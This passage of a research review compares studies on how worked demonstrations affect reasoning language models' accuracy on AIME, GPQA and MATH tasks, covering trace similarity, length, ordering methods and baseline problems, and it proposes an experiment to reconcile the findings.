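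Wang and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. In their example, the demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, to make two four-digit numbers that are as close as possible. The query is about numbers made of the same digits that are divisible by 22, and the model again made two groups, each adding up to 18. The example is weaker than it looks because that step is correct: divisibility by 11 requires the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to add up to 18 each. The model's mistake must lie in how it justified or used the step.

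The other proposed cause is that a model fails to extract a useful method from the demonstration and apply it. In one example, the demonstration lists every forbidden pair of neighbours. The query concerns a row of 16 chairs in which nobody may sit between two other people, so the model should have listed the forbidden groups of three. Instead, it assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which rules out many permitted arrangements.

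A further test separated the effect on the reasoning from the effect on the answer. With D for the demonstrations, x for the query, r for the model's reasoning and y for its answer,

p(r, y | x, D) = p(r | x, D) × p(y | x, r, D)

Removing the demonstrations after the model had reasoned, but before it answered, gave higher accuracy than keeping them in the prompt throughout. Accuracy was still lower than with no demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore seem to affect both the reasoning and the answer.

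### Replacing the trace with general advice

The remedy in *From Harm to Help* keeps the demonstration but never lets the model solve the query with the worked trace in view:

1. The model compares the demonstration's question with the query and notes how they differ.
2. It reads the trace and extracts the strategies that are likely to carry over.
3. It solves the query using these notes, without the trace.

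An extended version then has the model criticise and revise its reasoning up to three times. Both versions make the model process the query several times, so Wang and colleagues also compared them with majority votes over independent attempts. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No demonstrations | Vote over 3 | Advice | Vote over 32 | Advice and revision |
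|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

The advice turned a loss into a gain, but most of that gain may come from the extra computation. A vote over three attempts, without demonstrations, produced more than half of the gain for two of the three models. A vote over 32 attempts beat the extended version every time except on GPQA, where the extended version won for two of the three models. The comparison lacks a control in which the model extracts advice from an unrelated demonstration, so it can't show how much the content of the demonstration contributed.

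### A baseline that was too low

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of reasoning models, found large gains from worked demonstrations. It tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% with no demonstrations, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. The researchers attribute the gains to demonstrations restraining the models' overthinking. This model's reasoning contained an average of 414 second thoughts per problem, such as "Wait", without demonstrations and 2.6 with five.

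Reconsidering hundreds of times per problem suggests that a model is stuck in a loop. The prompt was a plain "Question:" and "Answer:", and the researchers used greedy decoding, which makes repetition more likely. Without demonstrations, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 6.7% in this study, but it scored 50.0% on the following year's exam in tests by Wang and colleagues. A difference in exam difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap that large. One of the five models, based on Llama, did fairly well without demonstrations, at 36.7%, and five demonstrations lowered its score to 23.3%. The large gains probably came from demonstrations making up for a bad prompt.

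### From 16 to 128 worked demonstrations

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used far more demonstrations, with short solutions taken from the benchmarks. On classification tasks, accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, models without a reasoning mode, including Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable and often got worse. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two other reasoning models on geometry and number theory problems from MATH and on questions about detective novels.

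| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Detective novels | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Detective novels | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

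In the main result, Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.18% to 73.07%, with 24% fewer reasoning tokens. All of the rise came between 64 and 128 demonstrations. GPT-5.2 did not improve on geometry, and Qwen3-14B got worse on the detective novels, so more worked demonstrations do not always help a model with a reasoning mode. With 128 demonstrations and its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B scored only 65.76% on geometry.

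Chung and colleagues interpret the shorter reasoning as a sign that the model had absorbed the procedures, but it might also have copied the brevity of the solutions in its prompt. To test whether the procedures mattered, they replaced the solution in every demonstration with the one from the first, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. Qwen3-14B still rose from 67.01% to 70.56%, about half the gain it made with the proper solutions, and Qwen3-8B kept almost nine tenths of its gain. At 128 demonstrations, the proper solutions led by 2.5 points for the larger model and 1.3 for the smaller. The scores are consistent with a test set of 479 problems, which would make these leads 12 problems and 6. Most of the improvement came from something other than the worked steps.

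### Choosing and ordering worked demonstrations

Retrieving the nearest examples worked well for factual questions and for classification with many labels. Chung and colleagues confirmed this on bank customers' messages, but on all three reasoning tasks the most similar problems did worse than both the least similar ones and a set chosen without regard to similarity. Two problems can use the same words but need different methods. In one query, the two short sides of a right-angled triangle are 60 and 80, and the task is to find the part of the longest side cut off by a perpendicular from the opposite corner. The retrieved problem also has right-angled triangles in a diagram, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles, which the query doesn't have.

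Solutions the model had written itself usually worked better as demonstrations than those from the benchmark. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6% using benchmark solutions and 35.6% using its own, even though the researchers had deliberately kept only the model's solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

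They also tried five random orders of each set of demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, order mattered less on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks. A repeat with a new set of demonstrations only partly supported the reasoning result. On number theory, Qwen3-8B's standard deviation rose from 0.81 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.42 with 128, but Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

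Their ordering method aims for a gradual change from one demonstration to the next. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the vectors of three consecutive demonstrations, the turn at the middle one is

θ = arccos[(e₂ − e₁) · (e₃ − e₂) ÷ (‖e₂ − e₁‖ ‖e₃ − e₂‖)]

For demonstrations at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the order 0, 1, 2 has no turn, while 0, 2, 1 doubles back, a turn of 180 degrees. The method looks for an order with a small total turn:

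1. An encoder turns each whole demonstration, with its question, solution and answer, into a vector.
2. A program gives each pair of demonstrations a cost, made up of the distance between them and an estimate of how sharply the path would turn. The estimate is high when a third demonstration lies between the two, because a path that skipped it would have to come back.
3. The program finds a cheap round trip through all the demonstrations and breaks it at the longest link. It does this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest path.

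The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. The average gain was about 1.6 points over the 24 combinations of model, task and number of demonstrations in the main comparison, and five combinations got slightly worse. The method also beat a deliberately jerky order of the same demonstrations in all 16 comparisons, by up to 7.7 points. This is good evidence that abrupt changes between demonstrations hurt performance, but weaker evidence for using the method in practice, where the alternative is an ordinary order or the best of several that a developer has tried.

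### Why one study found harm and the other a gain

Wang and colleagues found that worked demonstrations harm reasoning models' performance, while Chung and colleagues found that demonstrations can improve it. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Wang and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | DeepSeek-R1 traces, averaging 6,142 tokens for AIME | Benchmark solutions, under about 1,000 tokens on average |
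| Selection | Most similar to the query | Same set for all queries in the main tests |
| Number | 1 to 3 | 16 to 128 |
| Compared with | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
| Tasks | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond | Parts of MATH, detective novels |

The results may not conflict, because Chung and colleagues do not report how the models score without demonstrations. If Qwen3-14B scored 75% on geometry with an empty prompt, 16 demonstrations would have lowered its score by about 9 points, and 128 would have reversed most of that drop. The type of model cannot fully explain the difference between the results, since both studies included Qwen3-8B.

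Part of the harm probably comes from using demonstrations that are similar to the question. Wang and colleagues always used the most similar problems, the choice that did worst in the other study, and they propose copying from a similar problem as one cause.

Trace length is another likely cause. Wang and colleagues capped the combined prompt and reply at 32,000 tokens in their tests. Three average AIME traces fill more than half of that, so a model could run out of room before it finished a hard problem. The losses were smaller on GPQA, where the traces were about half as long, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

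The evidence on whether it matters who wrote the solutions is mixed. When Qwen3-8B received solutions to number theory problems from the larger Qwen3-14B, it did better than with its own at 16 and 32 demonstrations, but much worse at 128 (81.2% against 88.5%). Solutions from a stronger model are therefore not necessarily harmful, at least when there are few demonstrations. The distilled models' familiarity with DeepSeek-R1's style did not protect them either.

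One experiment could separate these explanations. It would run a single model, such as Qwen3-14B, on several years of AIME problems and on the MATH geometry problems, starting from no demonstrations. It would cross short solutions with DeepSeek-R1 traces, and random choice with similarity, and set aside the same amount of room for the model's own reasoning every time. Long traces would have to stop at about 16, which already take up 98,000 tokens. A further condition would replace the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length. Each explanation predicts a different result:

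| If the cause is | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Different baselines | With short solutions, accuracy falls from 0 to 16 demonstrations and then recovers |
| Similarity | Random traces do little harm, and similar ones do much more |
| Too little room to reason | The harm from traces disappears once the model has enough room |
| Length itself | Unrelated text does as much harm as traces, even with enough room |
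| Long traces as models to imitate | Traces do harm with enough room, and unrelated text does not |
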